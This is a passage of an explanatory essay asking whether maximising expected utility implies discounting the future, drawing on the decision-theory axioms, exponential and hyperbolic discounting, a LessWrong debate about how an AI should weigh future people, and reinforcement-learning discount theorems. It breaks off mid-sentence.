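# Does maximising expected utility lead to discounting the future?

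## What do expected utility and discounting mean, and what was claimed?

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Discounting means counting a good for less the later it comes. Economists often use the two together. To decide whether a sea wall is worth its price, for example, they may estimate how likely floods are over the coming century, then discount later benefits by a few per cent a year. Using probabilities is part of expected utility theory, but people disagree about whether discounting is an extra assumption or follows from careful reasoning about probabilities.

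Some hold that an agent who maximises expected utility never needs an instruction to discount the future, because maximising already produces whatever discounting is appropriate. The claim is attractive because it would replace a disputed number, the discount rate, with facts about risk that can be investigated. Whether it is true depends on what goes into the utility function.

### Expected utility

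Expected utility theory describes an agent, which may be a person, a firm or a machine, choosing among several actions. Each action may lead to any of several outcomes. An outcome is a whole course of events with its dates, so rescuing three people this afternoon and rescuing three people in fifty years are different outcomes. The agent gives each outcome a probability, which measures how likely the action is to lead to it. The agent also gives each outcome a utility, which Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines as a measure of how much the agent prefers the outcome, or ought to prefer it, to the alternatives.

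The expected utility of an action is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each utility weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

Here a is the action, the sum runs over every outcome o, p(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and u(o) is the outcome's utility. In the handbook entry *Decision Theory*, the rule of choice is to prefer acts with higher expected utility.

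Suppose a coastguard has one boat and can send it to only one of two wrecks. The boat will certainly save two people if it goes to the nearer wreck. The farther wreck has five people aboard, but the boat has only an even chance of arriving in time to save them. If utility is the number of lives saved, the nearer wreck has an expected utility of 2 and the farther one has 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, so the boat should go to the farther wreck. Now suppose utility is the square root of the number saved, so each further life adds less than the one before. The expected utility is then about 1.41 for the nearer wreck and 1.12 for the farther one, so the boat should go to the nearer wreck.

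The coastguard maximises expected utility in both calculations. The decision changed because the utility function changed, and the coastguard had to supply that function. The theory's axioms, such as transitivity, require an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another, but they allow many different utility functions.

### Discounting

Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a long review of the research, use the term "intertemporal choices" for decisions that trade off costs and benefits at different times. The usual model of such choices is a sum over dates:

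U = Σ D(t) · u(t)

In this formula, u(t) is the utility of what happens t years from now. D(t) is the discount function, the weight the agent gives now to a good of fixed size t years away. By convention D(0) = 1, so the present counts in full, and a discounter's later weights lie between 0 and 1. An agent with D(t) = 1 at every date does not discount.

Most economists who use the model choose a discount function that falls by the same proportion every year, D(t) = e^(−rt), where r is the discount rate. At r = 3% a good one year away has a weight of about 0.97, a good ten years away 0.74, a good fifty years away 0.22 and a good a century away 0.05. (Economists who compound once a year write 1/(1 + ρ)^t instead. For small rates the two versions differ very little, and the rates below are continuously compounded unless the text says otherwise.)

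*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a philosophy paper, lists some large assumptions in the model. One is that the agent's attitude to time can be separated from its utility for the goods themselves. Another is that the agent discounts every kind of good at the same rate. The paper credits Frank Ramsey and Paul Samuelson with inventing the model, and reports that neither recommended it as a guide to conduct. Samuelson proposed the constant rate for simplicity, and in 1937 he dismissed the idea that such an exercise could bear on ethical judgments of policy. Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting utility over time is "a practice which is ethically indefensible". Later economists nevertheless came to treat the constant rate as a standard of rationality.

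The discounted sum U is a single number attached to a whole dated course of events, so it can be used as u(o) in the formula for expected utility. The undiscounted sum can be used in the same way. An agent who calculates the probability-weighted average of either sum for each action, and picks the action with the highest average, is maximising expected utility.

### Built-in and derived discounting

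Someone may choose the earlier of two goods because they prefer to have good things sooner, because they doubt that the later one will arrive, or because they expect to be too frail to enjoy it. The choice alone therefore doesn't show that they care about timing for its own sake.

Built-in discounting, which economists call pure time preference, means that the utility function itself gives less weight to later goods. A person who discounts in this way would take the earlier of two goods even if both were certain and equally enjoyable, and they differed only in timing. Derived discounting, often called instrumental discounting, is a preference for the earlier good that comes from risk, ageing, limited foresight or similar facts, and would disappear without them. In this case, the agent's utility function gives a good the same weight whatever its date.

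Temporal neutrality, the practice of giving equal weight to equal goods whatever their date, rules out built-in discounting but permits derived discounting. John Rawls made this distinction in 1971, in a passage that *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* quotes at length. He wrote that a present advantage may count for more because it is more certain, and that people should consider how their situation and capacity for enjoyment will change, but that none of this justifies preferring a smaller present good merely because of when it occurs. The paper also gives an example from the economist Robert Strotz in which the date matters a great deal but temporal neutrality still holds. Someone who orders champagne for a birthday values it far less afterwards because they care about the birthday, and if the birthday moved, the best delivery date would move with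 it.

Much of the economic literature depends on distinguishing time preference from the many other considerations that influence choices over time. Frederick and colleagues stress this distinction. A later review, *Measuring Time Preferences*, similarly argues that when people in experiments choose between earlier and later payments, their choices depend partly on factors other than their underlying time preference.

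A formula from standard economic models, which the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Sophie's Choice as a Time Traveler* explains, shows the two side by side:

r = δ + ηg

The rate r applies to resources and is the sum of δ and ηg. The growth rate of consumption is g, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. Their product, ηg, is derived discounting, because an extra dollar will do less good if later people are richer. The rate at which the model discounts well-being itself is δ, and this discounting is built into the model. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year, η is 1.5 and δ is zero. Then r is 3%. It is also 3% if there is no growth and δ is 3%, so an investor who looks only at returns on money could not tell the two cases apart. A doctor comparing lives could, because a life saved in fifty years counts in full when δ is zero but for less than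 a quarter of a life saved today when δ is 3%.

One participant in a LessWrong discussion proposed testing which kind of discounting an agent has by changing the risks it faces. If the agent begins to care more about later rewards when its life becomes safer, its discounting was a response to the danger of dying. If its discounting stays the same, that is evidence that it was built in. Many agents might have both kinds, in which case one would work out how much discounting to expect from mortality, ageing and uncertainty, and count the rest as built in.

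### Three lives today or four in fifty years

The dispute over whether maximising expected utility leads to discounting the future took place on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence. A convenient test question from the dispute is whether it is better to save three lives today or four lives in fifty years.

The question is a useful test only if we assume that utility is linear in lives saved (four lives are worth four times as much as one), that both rescues are certain to succeed, and that the people concerned are alike. Other participants on the site saw the need for similar conditions. One considered whether a poor family should have clean water in one year or a second family in the next. He was indifferent between the two years, provided that both families would survive in any case, a hard year would not damage the year after it, the offer would not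 come again, and an early start would bring no snowballing benefits.

With the stipulations in place, the answer depends only on the weight that the agent gives to a life fifty years away. The two options are equally good when

4 · D(50) = 3

which means that D(50) is three quarters. Putting in the exponential discount function gives

4 · e^(−50r) = 3, so r = ln(4/3) / 50 ≈ 0.2877 / 50 ≈ 0.00575

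The break-even discount rate is therefore about 0.575% a year. An agent saves the four if its rate is lower than this and the three if its rate is higher.

| Discount rate per year | Weight of a life 50 years away | Four later lives, in present lives | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.00 | four later |
| 0.5% | 0.78 | 3.12 | four later |
| 0.575% | 0.75 | 3.00 | equal |
| 1% | 0.61 | 2.43 | three now |
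| 3% | 0.22 | 0.89 | three now |
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.33 | three now |

The break-even rate is low. At 3%, the four later lives together count as 0.89 of one life now, so an agent with that rate would rather save one person today than four in fifty years, and it would take fourteen later lives to outweigh the three lives now. The effect grows over longer periods. The essay *Chasing Infinities* compounds a 5% rate once a year, so that ten lives today balance almost 34 lives in 25 years, 1,315 lives in a century and about 393 billion lives in 500 years. Its writer found this counterintuitive, as most readers probably will.

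The break-even rate also depends on the assumption that utility is linear in the number of lives saved. If utility were the square root of that number, the advantage of saving four lives over three would shrink, and the break-even rate would fall to about 0.29%. Rationality doesn't require linearity, and one can reasonably doubt it, but assuming it here keeps the question about time separate from the question of how to value different numbers of lives.

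### The exchange on LessWrong

The argument began in a discussion of how a future AI might combine the wishes of all human beings into one set of goals. A commenter who wrote as Perplexed asked how such a system should treat people who live at different times, and he proposed exponential discounting. In 2100, the system should mostly serve people alive then. It should give some consideration to 2110, because people in 2100 would care somewhat about 2110, and less to 2200.

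Tim Tyler replied that no discounting scheme was necessary, because just maximising expected utility would produce what was needed "automatically". He gave the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. He said it does not focus on promoting pawns (getting them to the far side of the board, where they become stronger pieces) on its first move, even though its programmers gave it the distant, undiscounted goal of winning the game. Another commenter doubted that this described Deep Blue accurately. Tyler was happy to drop the example but maintained his point.

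When Perplexed pressed him for an explanation, Tyler argued that building discounting into a machine is usually a mistake, because the machine can work out for itself how much discounting suits its circumstances and abilities, and will do so better than its makers. He compared discounting to other intermediate goals. He said the makers should specify their preferences about possible states of the universe and leave the rest to the machine.

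Perplexed replied that discounting is an answer to the test question of whether it is better to save three lives today or four in fifty years, and that this is the same as asking which has the higher expected utility now. Everyone in the dispute wanted to maximise expected utility as they judged it at the time, whatever they thought about discounting, so the instruction to maximise it cannot settle whether to discount.

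On this point Perplexed was right, and the figures above show why. Take one agent with no discounting and another with a built-in rate of 1%. The first compares 4 with 3 and saves the four. The second compares 2.43 with 3 and saves the three. Each has picked the option with the higher expected utility by its own utility function, and repeating the instruction to either of them would change nothing. (Perplexed had a second complaint, that Tyler elsewhere attached utilities to actions when economists usually attach them to outcomes, but the argument about the test question does not depend on it.)

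A narrower version of Tyler's position still holds, though. He named four causes that lead an agent to discount the future even if it has no discounting built in. Agents are mortal, and may die before the future utility arrives. They age, so a good is worth more to them while they are young and vigorous; a participant in a related thread said he would much rather have his grandmother's inheritance now than years later, when he would be less fit to use it. Agents also have a limited ability to predict an uncertain future. Finally, their actions now have only a weak and unreliable influence on what happens much later. Tyler thought these causes accounted for most of the discounting found in living things, but he allowed some role for evolved shortcuts and "just plain stupidity".

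As Tyler pointed out, most items on the list are facts about the agent's own abilities and limits. An agent that overcame ageing, or learned to predict better, would discount differently unless someone had fixed its discounting in advance. His main practical argument is that a rate written into the utility function stays the same even after the dangers that made it sensible have gone.

None of the four causes applies in the test question as stipulated, where both rescues are certain and the lives are equally good. Tyler's date-indifferent maximiser would therefore save the four. If the later rescue instead had less than a 75% chance of success, its expected number of lives saved would be below three, and the same maximiser would save the three today. It would then make the same choice as an agent with a built-in discount rate above 0.575% would make in the certain case, even though it has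 no preference about dates.

Perplexed accepted that discounting is often instrumental and asked whether it always is. His own view was that rational and moral agents may also discount for fundamental reasons, and that to find out whether they do, one has to ask them. He took temporal neutrality to rest on a confusion between two principles. Write V with a subscript for the moment at which someone does the valuing. Temporal neutrality requires that

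V_t(a life at t + 1) = V_t(a life at t + 101)

so that someone today values a life next year and a life a century after that equally. Time invariance requires only that

V_t(a life at t + 1) = V_(t+100)(a life at t + 101)

so that someone a hundred years from now values a life in their next year as much as we value one in ours. An agent with a built-in rate of 3% satisfies the second equation, since in any year it gives a life one year ahead a weight of 0.97. It violates the first, because it gives a life 101 years ahead a weight of about 0.05. Perplexed accepted time invariance and simply rejected neutrality. He complained that his opponents had offered nothing but assertion in support of a zero rate. In fairness he added that he had not yet argued for any other rate, beyond the remark that discounting avoids certain absurdities with endless futures.

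### What the claim could mean

Part of the trouble was that the word "automatically" can support claims of very different strength.

The claim might mean that the axioms of expected utility entail discounting, so that any agent who satisfied them would have to give later goods less weight. Facts about mortality or foresight would then be irrelevant, and a single coherent maximiser who valued all dates equally would refute the claim. Tyler does not seem to have believed it in this sense. He told Perplexed that one can specify a method of discounting if one really wants to, just as one can specify a value for collecting gold atoms. That makes sense only if discounting is optional.

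A more modest claim, which Tyler's four causes support, is that ordinary facts make a maximiser that is indifferent to dates act as if it discounted. Whether and how it does so depends on how likely it is to survive, how far ahead it can see, and how much its actions can achieve at a distance. The resulting discounting need not follow a smooth exponential curve or apply equally to every good, and it might be negative if waiting made an action more effective. Some agents may also have built-in discounting, but on this claim they do not need it to favour the present.

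Perplexed himself suggested a third possibility, that an endless future makes discounting unavoidable. He considered what an agent could be maximising, and thought that the utility of its next action alone would be a hopeless model of human motives. The plain sum of all future utilities did not make mathematical sense to him, because over an endless future it may be infinite whatever the agent does, and comparing infinite totals will not reveal the finite differences that should guide a choice. That left a discounted sum. If the argument works, it applies even to an immortal agent with perfect foresight, whom none of Tyler's causes would affect. Tyler replied that one could maximise utility over T years and let T grow without limit, and that T would never become too large to handle because no real agent can predict very far ahead.

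## Do the axioms of expected utility require later outcomes to count for less?

We can test the strongest reading of Tyler's claim by writing out the axioms and looking for an agent who satisfies all of them and weights all dates equally.

### The four axioms

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem on which expected utility theory now rests. They started from an agent's preferences and derived the utilities. The agent ranks lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Write A ≿ B if the agent likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B, and A ~ B if it is indifferent between them. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for a lottery that leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the axioms in this form:

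- Completeness: for any two lotteries, A ≿ B or B ≿ A (or both).
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Independence: A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for every lottery C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then some probability p makes pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana and is offered two coins with the same chance of heads. One pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the other pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The independence axiom requires them to prefer the coin with the apple, because the coins differ only in what they pay on heads. The continuity axiom requires that if an agent ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B to that agent.

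By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The preferences determine u except for its zero and its unit, which can be chosen freely, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales.

Each axiom has its critics. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that completeness excludes goals whose parts an agent cannot compare, and that independence excludes some attitudes to risk that many people have. These disputes are about comparison and risk, and they would arise even if all outcomes occurred at the same time.

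### Two agents who satisfy every axiom

Let n_t be the number of lives that an outcome saves t years from now, and assume that each outcome saves a finite number in total. Nora values an outcome by the total number of lives saved. Dan weights each life by when he saves it, with a discount rate r above zero:

u_Nora(o) = Σ n_t

u_Dan(o) = Σ e^(−rt) · n_t

Both rank lotteries by the expected value of their own function. To check them against the axioms, let u be either function and let EU(A) be the expected value of u in lottery A.

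Completeness holds because EU(A) and EU(B) are ordinary numbers, and of two numbers one is always at least as large as the other. Transitivity holds because "at least as large as" is transitive. For independence, the expected utility of pA + (1 − p)C is p·EU(A) + (1 − p)·EU(C). Comparing this with the same expression for B, the C terms cancel and the positive factor p drops out, which leaves EU(A) against EU(B). For continuity, take p = (EU(B) − EU(C)) / (EU(A) − EU(C)), which lies between 0 and 1 whenever B lies between A and C. (If A and C are equally good, any p will do.)

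This check works for any function u, so Nora and Dan both satisfy all four axioms. They still give opposite answers to the test question whenever Dan's rate is above the break-even rate of 0.575%, with Nora saving the four in fifty years and Dan saving the three today.

The axioms neither require nor forbid discounting, since Nora satisfies them without discounting lives and Dan satisfies them while doing so. They also allow stranger preferences, such as counting only the lives saved in odd-numbered years or giving each life more weight the later it is saved.

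The axioms leave open whether later outcomes count for less because they restrict only how an agent ranks mixtures of outcomes, and the date is part of each outcome. Replacing "today" and "in fifty years" with "in Lisbon" and "in Oslo" in the two options would not change the axioms.

The independence axiom requires an agent to ignore whatever two options have in common, but it applies only to alternatives that exclude each other, such as a coin landing heads or tails. It doesn't apply to goods that follow one another in a single life. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, gives the example of someone who enjoys a glass of wine now and then but not every day. How much this person wants wine on Thursday depends on whether they had it on Wednesday. They can still satisfy the axiom, because a whole week's pattern of drinking is one outcome and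 can have any utility.

They violate separability, the condition that preferences about some days do not depend on what happens on the others. Separability is an extra assumption, needed to express the utility of a whole history as a sum of values for its separate days. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, for complete and transitive preferences and at least three days, a strong form of separability is exactly what such a sum requires. So the discounted sum that economists use relies on an assumption about time that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not make, whatever the discount rate.

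William Stanley Jevons also kept probability and time preference apart when, in 1871, he considered how to spread a stock of goods over time. He proposed equalising v · p · q across periods, where v is the extra utility from one more unit, p is the probability of getting it and q is a discount factor for its distance in time. Someone with two pieces of cake might eat both today because the second may not survive until tomorrow (a low p) or because tomorrow's pleasure matters less to them (a low q). As Craig Callender recounts in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Jevons thought that a person of perfect good sense would allow for p and set q to 1. Expected utility theory weights outcomes by their probability, p, but has no rule for setting q.

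### Units of utility without dates

Some of the LessWrong dispute was about what a unit of utility is. Perplexed asked whether 10 units now are better or worse than 11 units in twenty years, and thought the answer depends on the discount rate. Another participant replied that Perplexed had misunderstood the units. On this "timeless" reading, utility belongs to a whole history of the world and already includes whatever the agent cares about in the timing of events. Eleven units are then better than ten, and it makes no sense to ask when they arrive or to treat them as something that could earn interest.

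This is the reading that fits the theorem, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's function assigns one number to each complete outcome. It also guards against counting a delay twice. If Dan's rate is 1%, the utility of saving four lives in fifty years is 2.43 units. Applying the rate again because those units are fifty years away would wrongly reduce them to 1.47.

Perplexed's question makes sense if the 10 and 11 are amounts of something experienced at a particular time, such as enjoyment. The later amount is then better for anyone whose discount rate is below about 0.48% a year.

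The timeless reading makes it true by definition that a rational agent does not discount utility. This does not imply that a rational agent gives equal weight to equal goods at different dates. Dan gives them unequal weight, and he does not discount utility in this sense either. Perplexed called the convention perfectly sensible but pointed out that it left him with two questions. The first was whether he, in 2011, got slightly more utility from a family having clean water in 2012 than from a similar family having it in 2013. The second was whether, if he did, he was making a moral error. He answered yes to the first and no to the second, and the axioms permit both of his answers.

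### What makes discounting exponential

Restricting how an agent weighs dates requires an additional principle about time. Perplexed proposed time invariance, which he called the "weak principle" to distinguish it from temporal neutrality, the "strong principle". He said the weak principle forces discounting to be exponential but allows a nonzero rate.

He was right about the rate, but the weak principle isn't enough to establish the exponential shape. A rescue fund that expects to operate for centuries could weight a life d years ahead by 1/(1 + 0.01d), a curve that economists call hyperbolic. The fund would satisfy the weak principle, because in every year it would give a life one year ahead a weight of about 0.99. If it faced the test question in 2026, four lives in fifty years would count as 4/1.5, or about 2.67, so it would prefer the three lives today.

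Suppose the fund, still in 2026, must choose between saving three lives in 2126 and four in 2176. The three count as 3/2 = 1.5 and the four as 4/2.5 = 1.6, so it plans to save the four. When 2126 arrives, the three lives are immediate and the four are fifty years away. This is the same choice as in the original test question, so the fund now prefers the three and abandons its plan, although it has learned nothing new.

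What the weak principle lacks is time consistency, the requirement that an agent keep to a plan unless it learns something. A third condition, stationarity, concerns a single moment of choice: delaying two goods by the same interval must not change which of them the agent prefers now. Write (x, t) for a good x on calendar date t, and put the moment at which the agent makes the comparison as a subscript on the preference. In a slight variant of the notation that Callender takes from the economist Yoram Halevy, the conditions are:

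Time invariance: (x, t) ≿_τ (y, s) if and only if (x, t + k) ≿_(τ+k) (y, s + k)

Time consistency: (x, t) ≿_τ (y, s) if and only if (x, t) ≿_(τ+k) (y, s)

Stationarity: (x, t) ≿_τ (y, s) if and only if (x, t + k) ≿_τ (y, s + k)

Under time invariance, both goods and the moment of choice move by k years. Under time consistency, only the moment of choice moves, and both goods must still be in the future. Under stationarity, only the goods move.

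Halevy showed in 2015 that any two of time invariance, time consistency and stationarity imply the third. The case that matters here is that the first two imply stationarity. Suppose that in 2026 an agent prefers x at date t to y at date s. By time invariance, an agent choosing k years later prefers x at t + k to y at s + k. By time consistency, the agent must already have that preference in 2026. So its preference in 2026 stays the same when k years are added to both dates, which is stationarity.

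Rescue funds with different weights show how the conditions come apart:

| How the fund weights lives | Time invariance | Time consistency | Stationarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−rd), where d is the delay from now | yes | yes | yes |
| 1/(1 + 0.01d), where d is the delay from now | yes | no | no |
| 1/(1 + 0.01m), where m is the number of years after 2026, whenever it chooses | no | yes | no |
| exponential, at 1% when it chooses in 2026 and 0.3% when it chooses in 2126 | no | no | yes |

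To see why the exponential curve is the only one in the first row, suppose the agent adds up weighted values, with D(t) as the weight of a good t years away and D(0) = 1. Suppose also that a chance p of saving a life in s years is exactly as good to it as certainly saving one in t years, so that p · D(s) = D(t). By stationarity it must remain indifferent when both dates move back by k years, so p · D(s + k) = D(t + k). Dividing one equation by the other gives D(s + k)/D(s) = D(t + k)/D(t). The proportion by which k more years reduce a weight is therefore the same from every starting point. Starting from the present, where the weight is 1, that proportion is D(k), and so

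D(t + k) = D(t) · D(k)

The weight for two years is the square of the one-year weight, and the weight for fifty years is the fiftieth power of the one-year weight. If D is continuous and positive, the only functions with this property are D(t) = e^(−rt), with r = −ln D(1).

No step in this derivation required D(1) to be less than 1. If a life next year has 0.99 of the weight of a life now, the rate is about 1% and four lives fifty years from now count as 2.42. If D(1) is exactly 1, the rate is zero and they count as 4. If D(1) is 1.01, the rate is about −1% and they count as 6.58. All three agents are invariant, consistent and stationary. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* derives the same family of functions from separability and stationarity, and compares how such agents would rank ways of spreading pleasure over nine days. An agent with no discounting is indifferent between daily amounts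 that rise from 1 to 9 and daily amounts that fall from 9 to 1. A discounter prefers the falling amounts, and an agent whose weights grow with time prefers the rising ones.

Perplexed also seems to have had consistency in mind, since he conceded elsewhere in the discussion that he would risk inconsistencies if he did not discount exponentially. Given that premise, his conclusion follows. Principles about time that he and his opponents could both accept determine the shape of the discount function but do not constrain the rate.

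### Strotz, and the difference between a date and a delay

The link between exponential discounting and keeping to one's plans goes back to 1955, when Robert Strotz asked under what conditions a person who keeps reconsidering a consumption plan would stick to it. Economists usually report his answer as a theorem that a plan is time consistent if and only if the person discounts exponentially. Many took this to show that exponential discounting is the rational kind, because a person who reverses a preference might pay to change a plan and later pay to change it back.

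The theorem, as usually reported, leaves out a premise, time invariance. Without it, the fund in the third row of the table is consistent even though its discounting isn't exponential. In 2026 it fixed a weight for each calendar year and never revised them, so in 2126 it saves the four as planned. But it answers the test question one way in 2026 and the other way in 2126, which time invariance rules out. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* agrees with the philosopher Katie Steele that Strotz meant to assume invariance. Strotz put preferences about particular dates, as in his champagne example, into the utility of the goods themselves and used the discount function only for delays.

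*Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, by the economist Eric Rasmusen, also separates the date from the delay. If a person attaches a discount factor to the year 2010, that factor is the same whether they plan in 2008 or in 2009, so their plans do not conflict even if the factors differ from year to year. A commenter in the discussion *What information can be derived about utility functions from behavior?* used this point to object to the usual proof, which covers agents that must keep measuring their weights from the present. The commenter doubted that consistency would still require exponential discounting if an agent could modify itself, because it might adopt weights tied less closely to the present.

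Someone can also violate stationarity without changing their mind. People often prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefer $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. They express both preferences at the same time, about different pairs of payments, so they change their mind only if they prefer the immediate $100 when the year is up. Few experimenters have gone back to check. Callender reports a study in rural Nigeria by Wendy Janssens and colleagues, who offered people such choices at two separate times. They found that 43.4% of people violated time consistency, but only about half of these also violated stationarity. By Halevy's result, the rest must have violated time invariance. More people violated invariance than either of the other conditions, so it can't be dismissed as a technicality.

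Stationarity has little appeal apart from this connection with consistency. The occasional wine drinker violates it, since they may prefer wine tonight to no wine tonight, but have the opposite preference if both options also include a glass the evening before. In a separate essay, Schwarz grants for the sake of argument that an ideal agent's past and future selves should agree about what is best, but singles out stationarity as one of the more questionable assumptions that the standard economic model adds.

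### Where a positive rate comes from

Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 theorem is one of the best-known foundations for exponential discounting, and it seems at first to imply a positive discount rate. It concerns preferences between single goods on single dates. Callender describes it as a system of five axioms, the fifth being stationarity. Fishburn and Rubinstein conclude that the agent prefers x at date t to y at date s exactly when δ^t · u(x) > δ^s · u(y), with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1.

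But Nora, who gives all dates equal weight, satisfies stationarity, since moving both goods back by ten years never changes her preference. No factor δ below 1 can describe her, because with such a factor a life saved today would always be better than a life saved tomorrow. She must therefore violate one of Fishburn and Rubinstein's other four axioms. She violates impatience, the axiom that getting a good sooner is better than getting the same good later. The theorem gives positive discounting because it assumes impatience, and stationarity then makes the discounting exponential.

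The theorem holds for any δ between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent ranks rescues at different dates by 0.99^t multiplied by the number of lives saved. Squaring every score leaves the ranking unchanged, and the scores are now 0.9801^t multiplied by the square of the number of lives. The same choices therefore fit a discount rate of about 1% with utility linear in lives, or about 2% with utility that rises with their square. For the same reason, the break-even rate in the test question halves if utility is the square root of the number saved. Both descriptions fit any choice between single goods that are certain to arrive on a given date. We can distinguish them by offering the agent gambles, because an agent who cares about the square of the number of lives will take risks that a linear agent refuses. So the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms make it possible to measure a discount rate, although they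 don't imply one.

In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans proved that impatience follows from other axioms, but his proof requires streams of goods that never end.

### Callender's derivation, and his case against it

If stationarity has little appeal of its own, defenders of exponential discounting need a better argument. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, offers one based on temporal neutrality, a doctrine that most of its defenders use to argue against any discounting.

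Callender distinguishes two ways of locating an event in time. A tensed description, as philosophers call it, places the event in the past, present or future, so "Carter's presidency is in the future" was true when Nixon was in office but is false now. A tenseless description places the event on a calendar or relative to other events, so "Nixon was president before Carter" is true whenever anyone says it. There are therefore two doctrines of neutrality, one that an event's tensed location should not affect its value, and the other that its tenseless location should not affect it.

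He then matches them with Halevy's conditions. Under time consistency, the goods keep their calendar dates and only "now" moves, so an agent who violates it must care about tensed location. Under time invariance, "now" and the goods move together and only their calendar dates change, so an agent who violates it must care about tenseless location. An agent who is neutral in both senses satisfies both conditions, and therefore satisfies stationarity and discounts exponentially if at all.

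Someone who discounts at 5% a year can count as neutral about time under both conditions, because they allow the interval between two goods to affect their relative value. An exponential discounter values a good in 2040 at a fixed fraction of the same good in 2030, and the fraction is the same whatever the present year is and for any two dates ten years apart. Temporal neutrality in the usual sense is a stronger requirement, and Callender discusses a "strict" neutrality intended to capture it. Someone who prefers a red car to a blue one should prefer it even if the blue car comes today and the red one in a hundred years. Stated this way, strict neutrality forces the discount rate to zero. In its formula, however, *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* compares two goods that arrive on the same date, and then the same two goods on another shared date. An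 agent with a 3% discount rate passes that test. To match the verbal version, the formula needs to let the two delivery dates differ.

Most economists share David Hume's view that preferences can be criticised for conflicting with one another, but not individually. A discount rate of 1% doesn't conflict with any other preference, so it isn't open to criticism on this view. Callender suspects that we must give up this view to conclude that the rate should be zero.

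Callender had made a similar argument in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, using the threat of exploitation to justify time consistency, and had then rejected it. One of his objections is that a person who reverses preferences loses money only to someone who knows when the reversals will come and at what price. Callender compares an exponential discounter who gives successive periods the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25 with someone who gives them the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.24. The second person can be exploited in principle, but may well never meet anyone able to profit from the difference. A deeper problem is that people change. If someone explained that they had bought a bright orange car because they wanted one ten years ago, we would think them odd rather than especially rational.

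He objects to time invariance because other things change with the date, and one can't cleanly remove them. People age, and they know roughly how long they can expect to live. If the whole world moved a year along the calendar, including everyone's ages and birthdays, nobody's preferences should change, but that amounts to renaming the years. If anything doesn't move with the rest, the shift introduces changes that people have good reasons to care about.

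These objections are quite strong against exponential discounting as a rule for an individual's life, the only use Callender discusses. He allows that the rule suits cases in which little will change, such as setting an alarm clock for the next morning. The objections are weaker in the test question, where the lives are other people's and the stipulations have removed ageing and risk. In any case, Callender and the defenders of exponential discounting disagree about the shape of discounting. If he is right, rational agents can weigh dates in more ways than the exponential family allows, and they can still give all dates equal weight.

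### Theorems about agents that maximise reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to collect numerical rewards, face the same question in practice. Their standard model multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, so γ = 0.99 means a discount rate of about 1% per step. Practitioners often chose a factor below 1 for mathematical convenience. Two theorems show which assumptions about preferences would justify that choice.

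Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that ranks prospects, each a starting state and a plan for acting from there. He uses slightly modified versions of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and adds three more. One makes the agent indifferent between plans that differ only in what they prescribe for situations that will never arise. Another, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank plans for the future the same way just before and just after taking an action.

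The discount factor appears when one combines dynamic consistency with the expected utility theorem. Before and after an action the agent has the same preferences over lotteries of later plans, and each of these rankings has its own utility function. Two utility functions for the same ranking can differ only in their zero and their unit, so one must equal a constant plus a positive multiple of the other:

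U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

The left side is the utility of taking action a in state s and then following plan Π. On the right, s′ is the next state, the constant R serves as a reward, and the multiplier Γ serves as a discount factor. The proof establishes only that Γ is positive. It can be 0.9, 1 or 1.2, and it can differ from one state and action to another.

The last of Pitis's axioms, horizon continuity, forces discounting in the long run. If an agent follows plan Π for n steps and then switches to another plan, the utility of doing so must approach the utility of following Π for ever as n grows. A switch that happens late enough therefore makes almost no difference. Pitis calls the axiom a mild version of impatience. For models with finitely many states, and under a technical condition, he proves that the accumulated discount factor must approach zero. Single steps can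 still increase the weight on later outcomes. If Γ alternates between 1.2 and 0.5, the weight falls by 40% every two steps and is about 0.6% of its original value after twenty steps.

In earlier theorems, Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein kept the factor at or below 1 at every step by assuming that all conceivable sequences of events have bounded utilities. Pitis objects that many of these sequences could never happen. For example, a chess program doesn't need to assign a utility to a game in which a player makes the same opening move forever.

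Horizon continuity restricts only the distant tail of an endless process. Pitis shows that tasks that end satisfy all seven axioms with no discounting (γ = 1). Even in an endless process, an agent could give the next thousand years full weight and discount only after that, so it would save the four lives in fifty years.

Bowling and colleagues set out to find the exact conditions under which maximising a sum of rewards can express an agent's goal. They point out that the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough if a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, because one can then define each reward as the change in the utility of the history. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, they need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let e be a single step of experience, and e·A the lottery A with that step put in front. In terms of utility, the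 axiom requires that

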